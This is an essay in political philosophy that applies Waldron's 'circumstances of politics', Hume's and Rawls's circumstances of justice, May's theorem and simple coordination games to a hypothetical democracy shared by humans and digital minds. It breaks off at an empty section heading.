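# Waldron's circumstances of politics as a basis for democracy between humans and digital minds

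## The conditions for justice and the conditions for politics

A group of people is in the "circumstances of politics" when its members feel they need a single decision for all of them but disagree about what it should be. The legal and political philosopher Jeremy Waldron set out the idea in *Law and Disagreement* (1999), a defence of elected legislatures. He modelled it on the "circumstances of justice", the conditions under which people have any use for rules of justice. David Hume described those conditions in the eighteenth century and John Rawls restated them in the twentieth. They include moderate scarcity, limited concern for others, vulnerability to attack, and a rough equality of strength and ability, such that no party can dominate the rest.

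Hume, Rawls and Waldron all had human societies in mind. Some philosophers now consider societies that humans would share with digital minds, meaning artificial systems, such as advanced AIs or software emulations of human brains, that may have moral or political claims. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, offer tentative norms for such a society. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that an AI system could in principle be a person in the political sense without having any feelings, though they do not think current systems qualify. A mixed polity is a political community that includes both humans and digital minds. Several of Hume's conditions could fail in a mixed polity, and on his view rules of justice would then lose their purpose. Waldron's two facts are less demanding and might still hold. No published work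 appears to apply them to digital minds, so applying them here is an inference from texts about people.

### Hume's conditions

Hume's first account, in the section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* called *Of the Origin of Justice and Property*, begins with human weakness. A lion has large needs and the strength to meet them, and an ox has little strength but small needs. Humans have large needs and little strength. Living in society compensates for this weakness, because people can combine their forces, divide their labour and help one another through bad luck.

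Society also gives people something to fight over. Hume sorts goods into three kinds: inner satisfaction, which nobody can take away; the advantages of the body, which an attacker can destroy but cannot use; and possessions, which a thief can carry off undamaged and which are too scarce to satisfy everyone. Human psychology makes conflict over possessions worse. Hume thinks that in most people the kind affections, taken together, outweigh the selfish ones. But people feel those affections first for family and friends, and someone who grabs goods for his children is nearly as dangerous to the peace as someone who grabs them for himself.

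The remedy is a convention in which each person leaves the others' goods alone on the understanding that they will do the same. Hume compares this to two men rowing a boat, who pull together without any promise because each sees the advantage of it. Ideas of property, right and obligation come only after this convention, and if nature became generous enough or people kind enough, nobody would have a reason to keep it.

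In *Of Justice*, a section of the later *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume tests the conditions by imagining each one removed. Without scarcity, everyone would already have whatever they could want, and nobody would bother to divide goods into mine and yours. People already treat air that way, and Hume adds that a country with plenty of land and little water may have property in water and none in land. Without limits on benevolence, contracts would be pointless, since nobody would need to bind a neighbour who already wanted to help. Families come close to this, and the closer they come, the less their members care who owns what.

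Both conditions can also fail in the opposite direction. Hume thinks that after a shipwreck, or in a starving city under siege, people do no wrong by taking what they need to survive, whoever owned it before. He also thinks a decent person stranded among ruffians may take up any sword within reach. So scarcity has to be moderate, and people have to favor themselves but still be able to see the advantage of fair dealing.

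Hume discusses rough equality later in the section, and much more briefly. He writes that society "supposes a degree of equality", and that rational creatures too weak ever to make humans feel their resentment could expect gentle treatment from humans but not justice. As before, the reasoning is that rules of justice are useful to people who would otherwise harm each other. A party with nothing to fear gains nothing by accepting these rules, so it has no reason to bargain.

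### Rawls's version

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) defines the circumstances of justice as the normal conditions under which human cooperation is "both possible and necessary". People share an interest in cooperating because everyone lives better that way than alone. Their interests also conflict because each prefers a larger share of what cooperation produces, and principles of justice determine how large each share should be.

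Rawls divides the conditions for justice into two groups. The objective circumstances concern people's situation. Many individuals live at the same time in a definite territory. Their powers are similar enough that none can dominate the rest, all are vulnerable to attack, and the others acting together can block anyone's plans. Resources are moderately scarce. The subjective circumstances concern the people themselves. They have different plans of life and make conflicting claims on the available resources. Their knowledge is incomplete and their judgment fallible, so they hold different religious, philosophical, political and social beliefs.

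Rawls is too modest when he says that this summary adds nothing essential to Hume. He makes rough equality one of the main conditions, though the *Treatise* section does not list it among the sources of justice. He also includes disagreement, which he attributes to ordinary human limits and not only to selfishness. Hume's example of a society that could do without justice is one where people love everyone as they love themselves, while Rawls's is an association of saints who agree on a common ideal. If saints hold different ideals, Rawls observes, their conflict can be as irreconcilable as any other, so goodwill is not enough to make justice unnecessary. Estlund (2016) makes a related point against the whole tradition in *What Is Circumstantial About Justice?*, arguing that justice might still apply among people with no moral flaws.

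Rawls is less clear than Hume about how much depends on rough equality. He often shortens his list of the circumstances of justice to two items, conflicting claims and moderate scarcity. A society with one overwhelmingly strong group could meet the short list if its members made competing claims on scarce goods, but it could not meet the full list, which includes rough equality. Hume uses equality of strength to explain why anyone would accept the rules of justice. Rawls treats it as part of the setting in which questions of justice arise, but the answers are not supposed to follow bargaining power, and he refuses to count "to each according to his threat advantage" as a conception of justice. Readers who think the weak have a claim to justice whatever they can do in return have less reason to fear the loss of equality than readers who side with Hume.

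### Waldron's two conditions

Waldron's list is shorter, with only two conditions. He says politics arises where citizens feel a need "for a common framework or decision or course of action" and there is "disagreement about what that framework, decision, or action should be" (quoted in Latham-Gambi 2020, *Jeremy Waldron and the Circumstances of Politics*). A common decision here is one rule or course of action that binds everyone in the group, including those who opposed it. Both conditions are necessary, since people who disagree can go their separate ways if they don't need a common decision. When they do need one and already agree on it, they can simply act.

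Waldron drew an analogy with the circumstances of justice in Hume and Rawls. A theory of justice can idealise a good deal, but it cannot assume unlimited resources, because the idea of a fair share would then mean nothing. Waldron thinks disagreement has the same place in political philosophy as scarcity has in a theory of justice. Waldron wrote in *The Dignity of Legislation* (1999) that, whatever else philosophers wish away, they should not wish away the fact that people live "alongside many with whom there is little prospect" of agreement about justice, rights or political morality.

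The complaint applies to Rawls among others. Rawls held that reasonable people will differ about religion, ethics and the good life. Bagg (2017) explains in *What Makes a Political Theory Political?* that Waldron accepts this but thinks Rawls was wrong to assume agreement about justice and social policy, within which people could safely carry on their other disagreements. In actual politics, citizens disagree about justice too. A review of *The Dignity of Legislation* in the *London Review of Books* traces Waldron's preference for legislatures over courts to this lack of consensus.

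The analogy also limits which considerations count. Latham-Gambi points out that Hume sets aside the warm feelings that hold families together when he asks what rules a large society needs, because those feelings are too weak to support trust among strangers. Waldron goes further and sets aside people's views about justice when he asks how a community should make its decisions. The community disagrees about those views, so they cannot settle how it should decide. Justifying majority voting on this basis requires further argument.

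The two lists differ on why people come into conflict, and this matters a great deal for a mixed polity. In Hume's account, people come into conflict mainly because they want the same things, while in Waldron's they disagree about what to do, and more wealth would not necessarily help. A society could end poverty and still have the disputes Bagg mentions over whether animals or unborn fetuses count as persons.

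Bagg doubts, though, that Waldron's conditions are as undemanding as they look. Bagg argues that Waldron treats majority decision as the fairest response to a need for law that everyone acknowledges, among people who are relatively equal and already agree on some basic rights. If so, Waldron's conditions include rough equality, as Hume's do, and a society that lost it would no longer meet either set. But Waldron's two-part definition doesn't mention equality. A powerful group and a weak one can both need a rule on some matter and disagree about its content. Bagg's objection therefore applies to how Waldron uses the definition, since both parts of it could hold in a society where majority voting was far from the obvious response.

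Rawls compares justice with physical courage, which people would have no occasion for if nothing threatened life and limb. Danger calls for courage but doesn't make anyone brave. Waldron's two facts likewise call for politics without making it democratic, since a dictator could meet the need for a common decision as well as a parliament could. A defender of democracy therefore has to show that a decision made by vote has something that a dictator's order lacks.

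That something is usually called legitimacy, the moral standing that entitles a government to enforce a decision on people who disagree with it. Estlund (2000), in *Jeremy Waldron on Law and Disagreement*, separates this permission to enforce from a citizen's duty to obey, since the state can have the permission even when the citizen has no such duty. A driver may do nothing wrong by running a stop sign when it is perfectly safe, and the state may still be entitled to impose a fine. On Estlund's reading, Waldron assumes that political authority must in principle be justifiable to each person it binds, even to many who are mistaken. If digital minds were members of the community, this requirement would naturally extend to justifying authority to them as well as to humans.

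### How Hume's conditions could fail for digital minds

Each of the older conditions could fail for a digital mind. Software needs computing power and electricity rather than food, clothing or lodging, and it might have all it wanted if both became cheap enough. Humans are limited in their generosity by nature, but developers could build a digital mind to care about others as much as about itself, and a set of copies might have no separate interests to protect from one another. A mind with a stored backup could lose the machine it runs on and resume on another, so an attack that would kill a human might only interrupt it briefly. As for equality, Bostrom and Shulman allow for AIs with superhuman capabilities and for reproduction that is rapid, cheap and industrial in scale. Rawls supposed that the others, by uniting, could always block one individual's plans, but an individual that can make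 a million copies of itself may have a larger force than the others combined.

Some of these changes could also go in the opposite direction. Cheap copying might soon bring scarcity back, and Bostrom and Shulman note that a universal basic income would soon require limits on reproduction. Digital minds would also be vulnerable in ways that humans are not. Whoever controls the hardware could imprison, copy or manipulate them without anyone outside noticing, which is why Bostrom and Shulman write that software piracy could amount to kidnapping. Hume thought that rules of justice had only possessions to protect, because a person's inner satisfactions are secure and bodily advantages are worthless to a thief. This reasoning fails for digital minds, because a thief who copies one gets its skills in full working order. Such a mind might need protective rules more than any human does, though either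 humans or digital minds could be the weaker party in a mixed polity, depending on who controls the machines.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar expect artificial persons to differ from humans in what makes them the same individual over time, what they need to keep existing, and why they would cooperate. They conclude that a polity containing both would have to rethink what its members owe one another, and that it would be a mistake to give artificial persons the same rights and duties as humans.

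Suppose the stronger side in a polity of humans and digital minds has plenty, cannot be hurt and gains nothing from cooperation. By Hume's reasoning, it would have grounds to be kind to the weaker side but not to accept rules of justice. The two sides might still share a territory, a power grid and a body of law, need a common rule for some of these, and disagree about what it should be. Would that be enough to give democratic procedures a purpose, or does voting depend on the same balance of power that Hume thought justice depended on?

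## How Waldron gets from disagreement to majority voting

Waldron's case for majority voting does not rely on a balance of power. It starts from the need for a common decision and from disagreement about what to decide, and it adds a moral claim about the respect people owe to one another's opinions. He developed it over several works, often while attacking judicial review, the practice of letting courts strike down laws that an elected legislature has passed. Pieced together from those works, the argument has five premises:

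1. The members of a group need a common decision on some matter.
2. They disagree about what the decision should be.
3. They cannot choose a procedure by asking which one gives the right results, because they disagree about which results are right.
4. The group owes equal respect to each member's view.
5. Majority decision gives each view the greatest weight it can have while every other view has the same weight.

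The conclusion is that the group should decide by majority vote.

Premises 1 and 2 state the circumstances of politics. These are facts that an outsider could check by watching how the group lives and listening to its arguments. Premise 4 is a moral claim, which observation alone can't establish. For example, an occupying army and the town it has captured may need a single curfew and disagree about the hour, but it doesn't follow that the townspeople should get a vote.

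In *Democracy and Disagreement*, Eisgruber (2002) compares Waldron with Thomas Hobbes to identify the moral step in Waldron's argument. Hobbes also thought that people disagree about justice and need someone to settle their disputes, but he concluded that any decision-maker would be better than none and recommended an absolute ruler. Waldron instead requires the decision procedure to show people equal respect.

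None of the listed premises refers to power. Bagg suspects that Waldron takes rough equality of power for granted, and if he does, the assumption probably comes in with premise 4. But equal respect doesn't presuppose equal power, because a strong person can owe equal respect to a weak person's views.

### Why the group needs one rule

Many disagreements don't require society to take a position. In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, Waldron (2006) gives the examples of what *Hamlet* means and whether bread and wine become the body and blood of Christ, as Catholic doctrine holds. But a society has to do something about rights issues such as abortion and hate speech, even though its members are no closer to agreeing about them. Waldron says a settlement gives people a basis for acting together while they continue to disagree.

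Suppose humans and digital minds trade with one another and need a rule for cases where a digital mind signs a contract and copies itself, and one of the copies then breaks the terms. Under rule A every copy is liable, and under rule B only the copy that broke the terms is. Most humans think A is fairer, and most digital minds think B is. If the two sides apply different rules, nobody can rely on a contract. This can be modeled as a small game, in which the numbers below stand for how good each side judges each result to be, with the humans' number first.

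| | Digital minds follow A | Digital minds follow B |
|---|---|---|
| Humans follow A | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Humans follow B | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Once humans have settled on A, digital minds get 2 by joining them and 0 by holding out. Humans likewise do better to join if digital minds have settled on B. Each side therefore prefers the rule it dislikes to having no common rule, and neither has a reason to break a rule that the other follows. The only difficulty is settling on one rule, since the two sides favor different ones. This differs from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by cheating whatever the other does.

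If the sides choose independently, the game has one equilibrium in which both randomise, with humans picking A three times in five and digital minds picking B three times in five. They then choose the same rule only 12 times in 25, and each side gets 1.2 on average, less than the 2 it would get if both followed the other side's preferred rule.

Waldron seems to have had this kind of problem in mind when he discussed coordination in *Law and Disagreement*. The source for this is Wikisum's *Waldron*, a set of anonymous graduate-student notes on the book, which the host site does not vouch for. According to the notes, Waldron compares the problem that law solves to the "battle of the sexes", the game theorists' name for a game like the one above. He distinguishes it from a prisoner's dilemma and from pure coordination, where people care only about doing the same thing. The notes illustrate this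 with the law of rape. Decent people refrain from rape out of respect for women, whatever the law says. They disagree about where the law should draw some of its lines, such as the age of consent, but each would still rather have some law than none.

According to the notes, a legal system can help by attaching sanctions to one of the options. In the contract game, a fine of 4 for following B would make A the better choice for both sides, whatever the other side did. The game explains why the two sides would want a procedure for choosing between A and B, but not why they would prefer a vote. Its zero payoffs also assume premise 1, since a side that could do just as well under its own rule would not need a common one.

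### Why results cannot pick the procedure

An obvious way to choose a procedure is to ask which one would produce the best decisions. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin took this approach to disputes about the rights that democracy depends on. He wanted whichever institution was most likely to settle them correctly to decide them, and he thought that would often be a court.

In *The Constitutional Conception of Democracy*, a chapter of *Law and Disagreement*, Waldron replies that a divided community cannot use this test. A libertarian will look for the procedures most likely to protect free markets, and a social democrat for those most likely to reduce inequality. They could design a constitution together only if they had already agreed on which results to aim for. Since they started out disagreeing, they would have needed a procedure to reach that agreement, and they could not have chosen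 that procedure by its results.

Some results-driven tests are harder to recognise. Waldron has heard people propose that a legislature's decision should stand unless it violates rights. But citizens often disagree about whether a law violates rights, so the proposal restarts the dispute that the procedure was supposed to settle. Similarly, opponents of abortion would have no reason to accept a procedure that its designers chose because it was likely to produce pro-choice laws.

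A mixed polity could have the same problem with a rule everyone approved of in the abstract. Suppose its founders agree to give the final say over copying to whichever body will best protect digital minds from exploitation. Some members think a limit on copying protects digital minds from being mass-produced as cheap labour. Others think it unjustly stops digital minds from having descendants. Each group will judge a different body to be the best protector.

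A community could avoid this problem with a more modest test, choosing the procedure most likely to find the truth about rights without deciding in advance what that truth is. Waldron accepts that this reason for choosing a procedure deserves weight. He isn't a relativist, and he thinks people can disagree in good faith about a question that has a correct answer. But he argues that the test does not favor courts, because judges spend much of their effort on old texts and precedents, while legislators can address the moral question directly. He contrasts a long and serious House of Commons debate on abortion in 1966 with *Roe v. Wade*, where the US Supreme Court gave only a few paragraphs to the moral issues. He concedes that if one institution were "clearly superior at determining what rights people really have", that would weigh very heavily in its favor.

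This concession is more dangerous in a mixed polity than in a human one. Judges and legislators have roughly the same mental abilities, so neither group is likely to be clearly better at deciding. Digital minds might reason far better than humans and know far more. If they were also clearly better at moral questions, premise 3 would not rule out a proposal to let them decide everything.

Waldron's best available reply comes from his later discussion of expertise. In *Why Do Bare Majorities Rule on Courts?*, he considers Condorcet's jury theorem. If three judges vote independently and each has a 0.6 chance of being right, a majority of them has a 0.648 chance of being right. With five judges, the chance rises to about 0.683. But if each judge is more likely to be wrong than right, adding judges makes the majority less likely to be right. Waldron thinks the theorem is no help with a decision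 such as a five-to-four ruling in favor of abortion rights, because opponents of abortion will put the chance that the five judges are right about this question near zero, and the calculation won't change their minds.

Humans who distrusted the values of digital minds would be in the same position. They could admit that digital minds were better at engineering or economics, where both sides accept the tests, and still deny that they were better judges of justice. Even if the humans were wrong, the digital minds could not prove their superior judgment to the people they wanted to govern, so appealing to it would not settle the dispute.

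### Equal respect and the right to take part

Waldron also thinks that a correct decision can wrong the people who were left out of making it. In *The Constitutional Conception of Democracy* he imagines that British politicians cannot agree on how to reform elections, and that the Queen imposes a new voting system. Even if the new system is more democratic than the old one, Britain has lost something, because the people or their representatives should have made the choice. New Zealand settled a similar question with two referendums, separated by about a year of public debate.

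In this story, the British would have lost the exercise of a right. Waldron holds that when a society needs a common decision and disagrees about it, everyone in the society has "the right to participate on equal terms" in making it. He bases this on the reason for giving people any rights. Treating someone as a bearer of rights means trusting them to think responsibly about how their interests relate to those of others. Someone who can do that can also take part in deciding what the law should be. Waldron writes of men and women, and whether a digital mind has the same capacity is a further question, but the capacity does not depend on strength.

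The right to participate also does not depend on being the best judge. In the 2006 article, Waldron points out that a mother has the right to decide whether to discipline her child on a bus, even if another passenger would decide more wisely. He also complains that Dworkin treats participation as something with good effects, such as reassuring citizens that others value their opinions. To Waldron, this sounds like a headmaster explaining the advantages of a school council. Digital minds that ran a country and consulted its humans to keep them content would be in the headmaster's position. The humans might be content and still have grounds for complaint, because their rulers could stop consulting them once doing so no longer had benefits.

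The political scientist Adam Przeworski has suggested that an election lets each side estimate its chances in a war, so that the losers can see that fighting would be useless. This assumes that all voters are about equally strong, and Przeworski admits that the argument fails once professionals do the fighting. If he were right, a few digital minds that could defeat any number of humans would learn nothing about their chances from a vote count. Waldron calls the argument "pretty threadbare" even for ordinary elections. In his view, the stronger side would still owe the weaker side's opinions equal respect, though it might not act on that obligation.

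The political theorist Charles Beitz objected that the step from equal respect to majority voting relies on an "implausibly narrow" idea of respect, because it ignores how the resulting decisions treat people. For example, a majority could count every vote fairly and still pass a law that humiliates the minority. Latham-Gambi quotes Waldron's reply that a broader idea of respect, which also covers outcomes, is "unusable in society's name in the circumstances of politics". People need a procedure partly because they disagree about what counts as respectful treatment.

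Suppose a polity of humans and digital minds wants a constitution that forbids disrespectful treatment of digital minds. Some members think that pausing a digital mind without its consent is like imprisoning an innocent person. Others think it is harmless if the mind resumes exactly where it left off. A constitution that included either view would decide the question in one side's favor before anyone had voted.

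Eisgruber objects that this doesn't get Waldron to majority rule. Majority rule is one of several competing interpretations of equal respect, and Eisgruber thinks almost everybody rejects its unrestricted form. Adopting it therefore favors one controversial view, which is what Waldron accuses Beitz of doing. Eisgruber is right, but Waldron's reply keeps some force, because majority rule can be neutral about what the group decides even though it isn't neutral about how the group should decide. It leaves open whether the law will allow pausing, unlike a constitution with a built-in answer.

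Eisgruber prefers another argument from the same book, that people have a right to govern themselves by their own judgments, especially about justice. He considers this an attractive moral position, and it does not have to be neutral. In a mixed polity, it would give humans a reason to keep voting on the hardest moral questions, even if they were tempted to vote only on trivial ones and leave the rest to better-informed minds.

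In *The Constitutional Conception of Democracy*, Waldron agrees with Dworkin that majority decisions are legitimate only under certain conditions, including free speech and freedom of association. He also takes seriously Dworkin's view that a minority despised by the majority may have no reason to accept the majority's decisions. But he adds that such contempt would make rule by judges or a monarch illegitimate too. If the humans in a mixed polity saw digital minds as equipment, or the digital minds saw humans as pests, replacing the legislature with a court would not solve the problem.

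### Respect for laws one voted against

According to Waldron, a law deserves some respect because people who disagreed, often about justice itself, managed to settle on a common course of action. He considers this an achievement whatever one thinks of the result. Capustin (2007), in *The Authority of Law in the Circumstances of Politics*, quotes his claim that a law passed by a legislature deserves this respect "without regard to" the merits of its content. Waldron admits that loyalty to such a law may feel like a moral betrayal to someone who thinks it unjust.

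Capustin defends the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's rival account of authority. For Raz, an authority normally has a claim to obedience if obeying it helps people do what they already have good reason to do. For example, drivers usually do better by keeping to the speed limit than by working out a safe speed themselves. Capustin argues that this account can also explain the authority of laws from large, divided legislatures.

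On Raz's account, a digital mind could gain authority over humans by consistently giving better directions than any human institution, but on Waldron's, even excellent directions would lack the respect due to a decision that a community had made together. Latham-Gambi thinks this respect has an expressive purpose, because citizens affirm their commitment to the political community by accepting a law they opposed.

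Still, voting is not the only way to reach a common decision despite disagreement. The leaders of two hostile groups can also do so by negotiating a settlement that binds both groups, without asking any of their followers. To criticise the leaders for leaving everyone else out, Waldron has to return to equal respect.

### The dissenting citizen

In the 2006 article Waldron imagines a citizen who has to live with a decision she thinks is wrong. Its supporters have failed to persuade her, though she is neither stupid nor unreasonable. They can now offer her only an account of how the decision was made. She asks why these people made it and she did not, and why those among them who agreed with her didn't get more weight.

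Waldron thinks defenders of an elected legislature have reasonably good answers for a citizen who objects to its decision. About five hundred legislators decide for a quarter of a billion Americans because voters chose them in elections that counted her vote equally with everyone else's. Legislators who agreed with her got no extra weight because her opponents could have demanded the same for theirs. The defenders in effect concede her first complaint, that she should have a say. But millions of others could make the same complaint, so each person gets as large a say as is compatible with an equal say for the rest.

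The case for letting the US Supreme Court decide is weaker. A president nominates its nine justices and the Senate approves them, so citizens have only a distant influence over who they are. The justices settle their disagreements by majority vote, but they have votes because of their job, not because they have a personal claim to equal treatment, so the fairness argument for majority voting does not apply to them. Waldron admits that real elections and legislatures have serious flaws, but he thinks legitimacy is partly comparative and that a legislature in reasonable condition does better than a court.

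The citizen could also be a digital mind living under a legislature that only humans elect. If it asked why the humans made the decision and it did not, they might assure it that they had considered its interests carefully, but that would not answer its question. A human living under a council of digital minds could ask the same thing, and hearing how intelligent the council was would not answer it either. The rulers in either case could reply that the complainer has no claim to equal respect, but that reply abandons premise 4 for a whole class of members and would need its own argument.

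In *Why Do Bare Majorities Rule on Courts?*, Waldron writes that a procedure should give the losing side a reason to accept the decision that does not depend on agreeing with it. He focuses on the citizen who lost because the winners already have a reason to like the decision.

### Equal weight and May's theorem

Waldron's answer to the citizen's second question depends on premise 5, that majority decision gives each view the greatest equal weight. He defends this premise only briefly in the 2006 article, calling the fairness argument for majority voting well known and citing a theorem by the mathematician Kenneth May. In *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, May (1952) proved that majority rule is the only voting rule for a choice between two options that meets four simple conditions.

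In the notation of Hansen (2009), in slides with the same title as May's paper, each voter's preference is 1 for option x, −1 for option y, or 0 for indifference. A voting rule turns every possible list of these numbers into a single result, which is 1 if x wins, −1 if y wins and 0 for a tie. Under simple majority decision x wins if more voters prefer x than prefer y, y wins in the opposite case, and equal numbers produce a tie. May's conditions are:

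- Decisiveness: the rule gives exactly one result for every list of votes, and a tie counts as a result.
- Equality: if two voters swap their votes, the result stays the same.
- Neutrality: if every voter switches sides, the result switches too.
- Positive responsiveness: if x is winning or tied, and one voter moves towards x while nobody else changes, x wins.

The proof starts from equality, which means that only the number of votes on each side can matter. If the two sides have the same number of votes and every voter switches sides, the totals don't change, so the result must stay the same. But neutrality requires the result to reverse, and only a tie meets both conditions. If x then gains one vote, it wins by positive responsiveness, and it keeps winning as it gains more. The same reasoning holds for y, so the side with more votes always wins.

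Other rules fail at least one condition. Letting one voter decide everything violates equality. Nebraska's top court can strike down a statute only if at least five of its seven judges agree, which violates neutrality because it favors upholding the law. A rule that declares a tie unless one side gets two-thirds of the votes satisfies the first three conditions but not the fourth, since one extra vote may not break the tie.

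Waldron's version of the fourth condition is that majority decision gives each vote as much weight as possible, whereas May's requires only that one vote be enough to break a tie. A separate calculation supports Waldron's version. If there are five voters and four of them are each equally likely to vote either way, the fifth decides the outcome under majority rule when the others split two against two, which happens in 6 cases out of 16. The fifth vote is decisive in 4 cases if a proposal needs four votes to pass, and in only 1 if it needs all five. Each rule treats the voters equally, but majority rule gives them all more influence. Estlund doubts that fairness requires this much, since a coin toss also treats everyone alike.

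May's theorem makes premise 5 harder to reject, because anyone who accepts that all views deserve equal weight but proposes a different egalitarian rule must say which of the four conditions they would give up, at least when there are two options. They might have a good reason to give one up. For instance, a polity might give up neutrality and require a large majority to erase every copy of a digital mind, because it could never reverse a mistaken erasure.

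With three or more options, majority preferences can form a cycle. For example, one third of voters might rank the options A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the last third C, A, B. Two-thirds of the voters then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Whichever option wins, a majority would have preferred another. A legislature can still reach a decision by voting on two options at a time, but then whoever sets the order of the votes may control the outcome.

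Dworkin persuaded Waldron to accept another limit on majority voting. If a lifeboat is overcrowded and someone has to go overboard, the passengers should not vote on who it will be, but they may vote on a general rule, such as drawing straws or making the oldest person leave. By the same reasoning, a mixed polity could vote on rules for shutting down digital minds but not on whether to shut down a particular one. However, a general rule can still single someone out. Everyone in the boat can see who the oldest passenger is, so a vote for that rule is nearly a vote against that person. Similarly, a rule that sacrificed minds without biological bodies first would be general in form, but every voter would know whom it targeted.

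Majority voting also has an awkward effect on the contract game. If humans and digital minds each had one vote as a group, they would tie every time. Majority rule breaks the tie by counting individual members. With sixty humans and forty digital minds, all voting with their own side, rule A wins, and the humans will win every later vote too. The procedure meets all of May's conditions and gives every vote equal weight, but the digital minds get 2 each time and never 3. Waldron mentions Alexis de Tocqueville's observation that Americans obey laws they dislike partly because today's minority may be part of tomorrow's majority. The forty digital minds would have no such hope unless some humans began to vote with them.

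## Whether humans and digital minds would need common decisions

The forty digital minds in that example lose every vote, but they do better under the humans' rule than with no common rule, because they get nothing in the contract game if they act separately. Waldron's argument requires something like this to be true in real life. If digital minds could manage without a common decision, premise 1 would be false, and the question of how to vote would not come up.

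Hume's conditions explain much of why humans need common decisions. People want the same scarce land, they can hurt one another, and no one is strong enough to impose a settlement on the rest. If these were the only reasons for common decisions, Waldron's first condition would fail whenever Hume's did, and it could not support democracy in a society where Hume's conditions no longer held.

### Removing Hume's conditions one at a time

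Hume tested his conditions by imagining each one gone, and Waldron's can be tested the same way. The table lists six matters on which humans and digital minds might want a common decision, and gives estimates of what would happen to each if one of Hume's conditions failed while the others held. The entries are inferences and do not come from a source.

| Matter | Nothing is scarce | Neither side can be hurt | One side is far stronger |
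|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing resources | Little need | Need remains | Stronger side can take what it wants |
| Security | Some need | No need | Mainly the weaker side needs rules |
| Technical standards | Need remains | Need remains | Stronger side can set them alone |
| Harms that spill over | Need remains | Only nuisances remain | Mainly the weaker side needs rules |
| Creating new minds | Abundance depends on a rule | Need remains | Stronger side can decide alone |
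| Acts in the community's name | Need remains | Need remains | Stronger side can speak for everyone |

If electricity and computing were abundant, nobody would need to divide them, which would remove the first item on the list but little else. Humans and digital minds would still have to record contracts in the same format to trade with each other, however rich they were. They would also still need common decisions about what their community does in its own name, such as whether to apologise for a past injustice, because it cannot both apologise and refuse to.

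Rules for creating new minds matter even more, because without them the abundance would not last. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) explain that software is so easy to copy that a digital population could grow exponentially until some resource ran out. If the population doubled every week, it would use up a millionfold increase in computing power in twenty weeks, since twenty doublings multiply a population by about 1.05 million. Wages could then fall towards the cost of running a machine, which might be too little for a human to live on. Shulman and Bostrom think humans would accept limits on their own reproduction if they could produce a baby every few minutes from garden waste. Parents might have to post a bond large enough to support the child, or get a permit under a quota.

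If goods were scarce again but neither side could hurt the other, humans and digital minds would need no rules against attacking each other, but they could still want to build on the same site. Enforcement would be harder, because many threats would no longer work. That would matter little for a rule like the one in the contract game, which neither side gains by breaking once both have adopted it. But each side would prefer to break a limit on pollution while the other kept to it, and might do so if nobody could punish it.

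More likely, only one side would be safe. A digital mind with backups in twenty countries might have little need for a law against murder, but its human neighbours would need one as much as ever.

If rough equality were lost, all six matters would still need a rule, but the stronger side could choose it alone. For example, it could publish its own contract format and leave the weaker side to adapt. Waldron's first condition is ambiguous here, because people can need a common rule without needing to make it together. An army occupying a town needs a single curfew but doesn't need the townspeople to agree to it, so any reason to consult them has to come from equal respect.

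### When one side can do better alone

The contract game can show how the need for a common rule depends on each side's alternatives. Suppose the digital minds can withdraw, apply their own rule among themselves and stop dealing with humans. Without a common rule, the humans still get 0, but the digital minds now get more than 0. As before, the humans' payoff comes first.

| Value of going alone to digital minds | Common rule A | Common rule B | No common rule | What digital minds want |
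|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 0, 0 | Either rule rather than none |
| 2.5 | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 0, 2.5 | Rule B or none |
| 4 | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 0, 4 | No common rule |

If going alone is worth 2.5 to the digital minds, they will join only under rule B. The humans will accept B, because it gives them 2 and they would otherwise get nothing. Both sides still want a common rule and still disagree about which is better, so Waldron's two conditions appear to hold. But a vote is of little use to the humans, because the digital minds would leave if the humans won.

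The digital minds might accept a procedure with an uncertain result if both sides committed to it in advance. If the procedure picks B with probability *p*, the digital minds can expect 2 + *p*, which is more than the 2.5 they can get alone only if *p* is above one half. If they could get 2.2 alone, they would need to win more than one time in five, and if they could get 2.9, more than nine times in ten. The better they can do alone, the more influence they can demand in return for joining. If sixty humans and forty digital minds took a majority vote and all voted for their own side, the digital minds would have no chance of winning, so they would stay out.

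If going alone is worth 4 to the digital minds, no common rule is good enough for them. The humans still get nothing by themselves and would welcome either rule, so only the humans need one. They might be able to secure the digital minds' cooperation by giving them part of the humans' share. A common rule produces a total of 5, so if benefits could be transferred without loss, the humans could raise the digital minds' share to just over 4 and keep almost 1 for themselves. But the amount they had to transfer would depend on how well the digital minds could do without them, and the arrangement would not give the humans an equal say in anything.

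Concern for humans could also lead the digital minds to prefer a common rule to going alone. If the numbers are each side's own benefit, and digital minds value a unit of benefit to humans at a fraction *w* of a unit for themselves, then rule A is worth 2 + 3*w* to them and rule B is worth 3 + 2*w*, while going alone is still worth 4. They prefer B to going alone once *w* is above one half, and they prefer even A once *w* is above two-thirds. Kindness here gives the stronger side a reason to want a common rule, whereas Hume thought that enough kindness would leave people with no use for rules of justice. If the digital minds cared about humans as much as about themselves, both rules would be worth 5 to them. They would then gain nothing from one rule winning over the other, though they might still disagree with the humans about which was fairer.

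Many things could change the value of acting alone, including who owns the machines. If digital minds ran on hardware that humans could switch off, the humans might be the ones who could manage alone, and they would insist on rule A. The time that common decisions take could also change that value. Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds could think at least thousands of times faster than humans. To a mind running a thousand times faster, the year of debate between New Zealand's two referendums would feel like a thousand years.

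The game also assumes that a side that leaves will not harm the other. Digital minds that stopped dealing with humans might still heat the rivers and buy up the land. The humans' result would then be below 0 and they would need a common rule more, but the digital minds would need one no more than before.

Scarcity, vulnerability and rough equality affect Waldron's first condition indirectly, by changing what each side could do without the other. They do not determine whether it is met, because the condition depends on mutual need, which neither requires rough equality nor follows from it. Two equally strong countries on opposite sides of an ocean may not need a common decision, while a powerful general needs a surgeon, whose careful work threats cannot guarantee.

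### Aristotle's gods and Hume's weaker creatures

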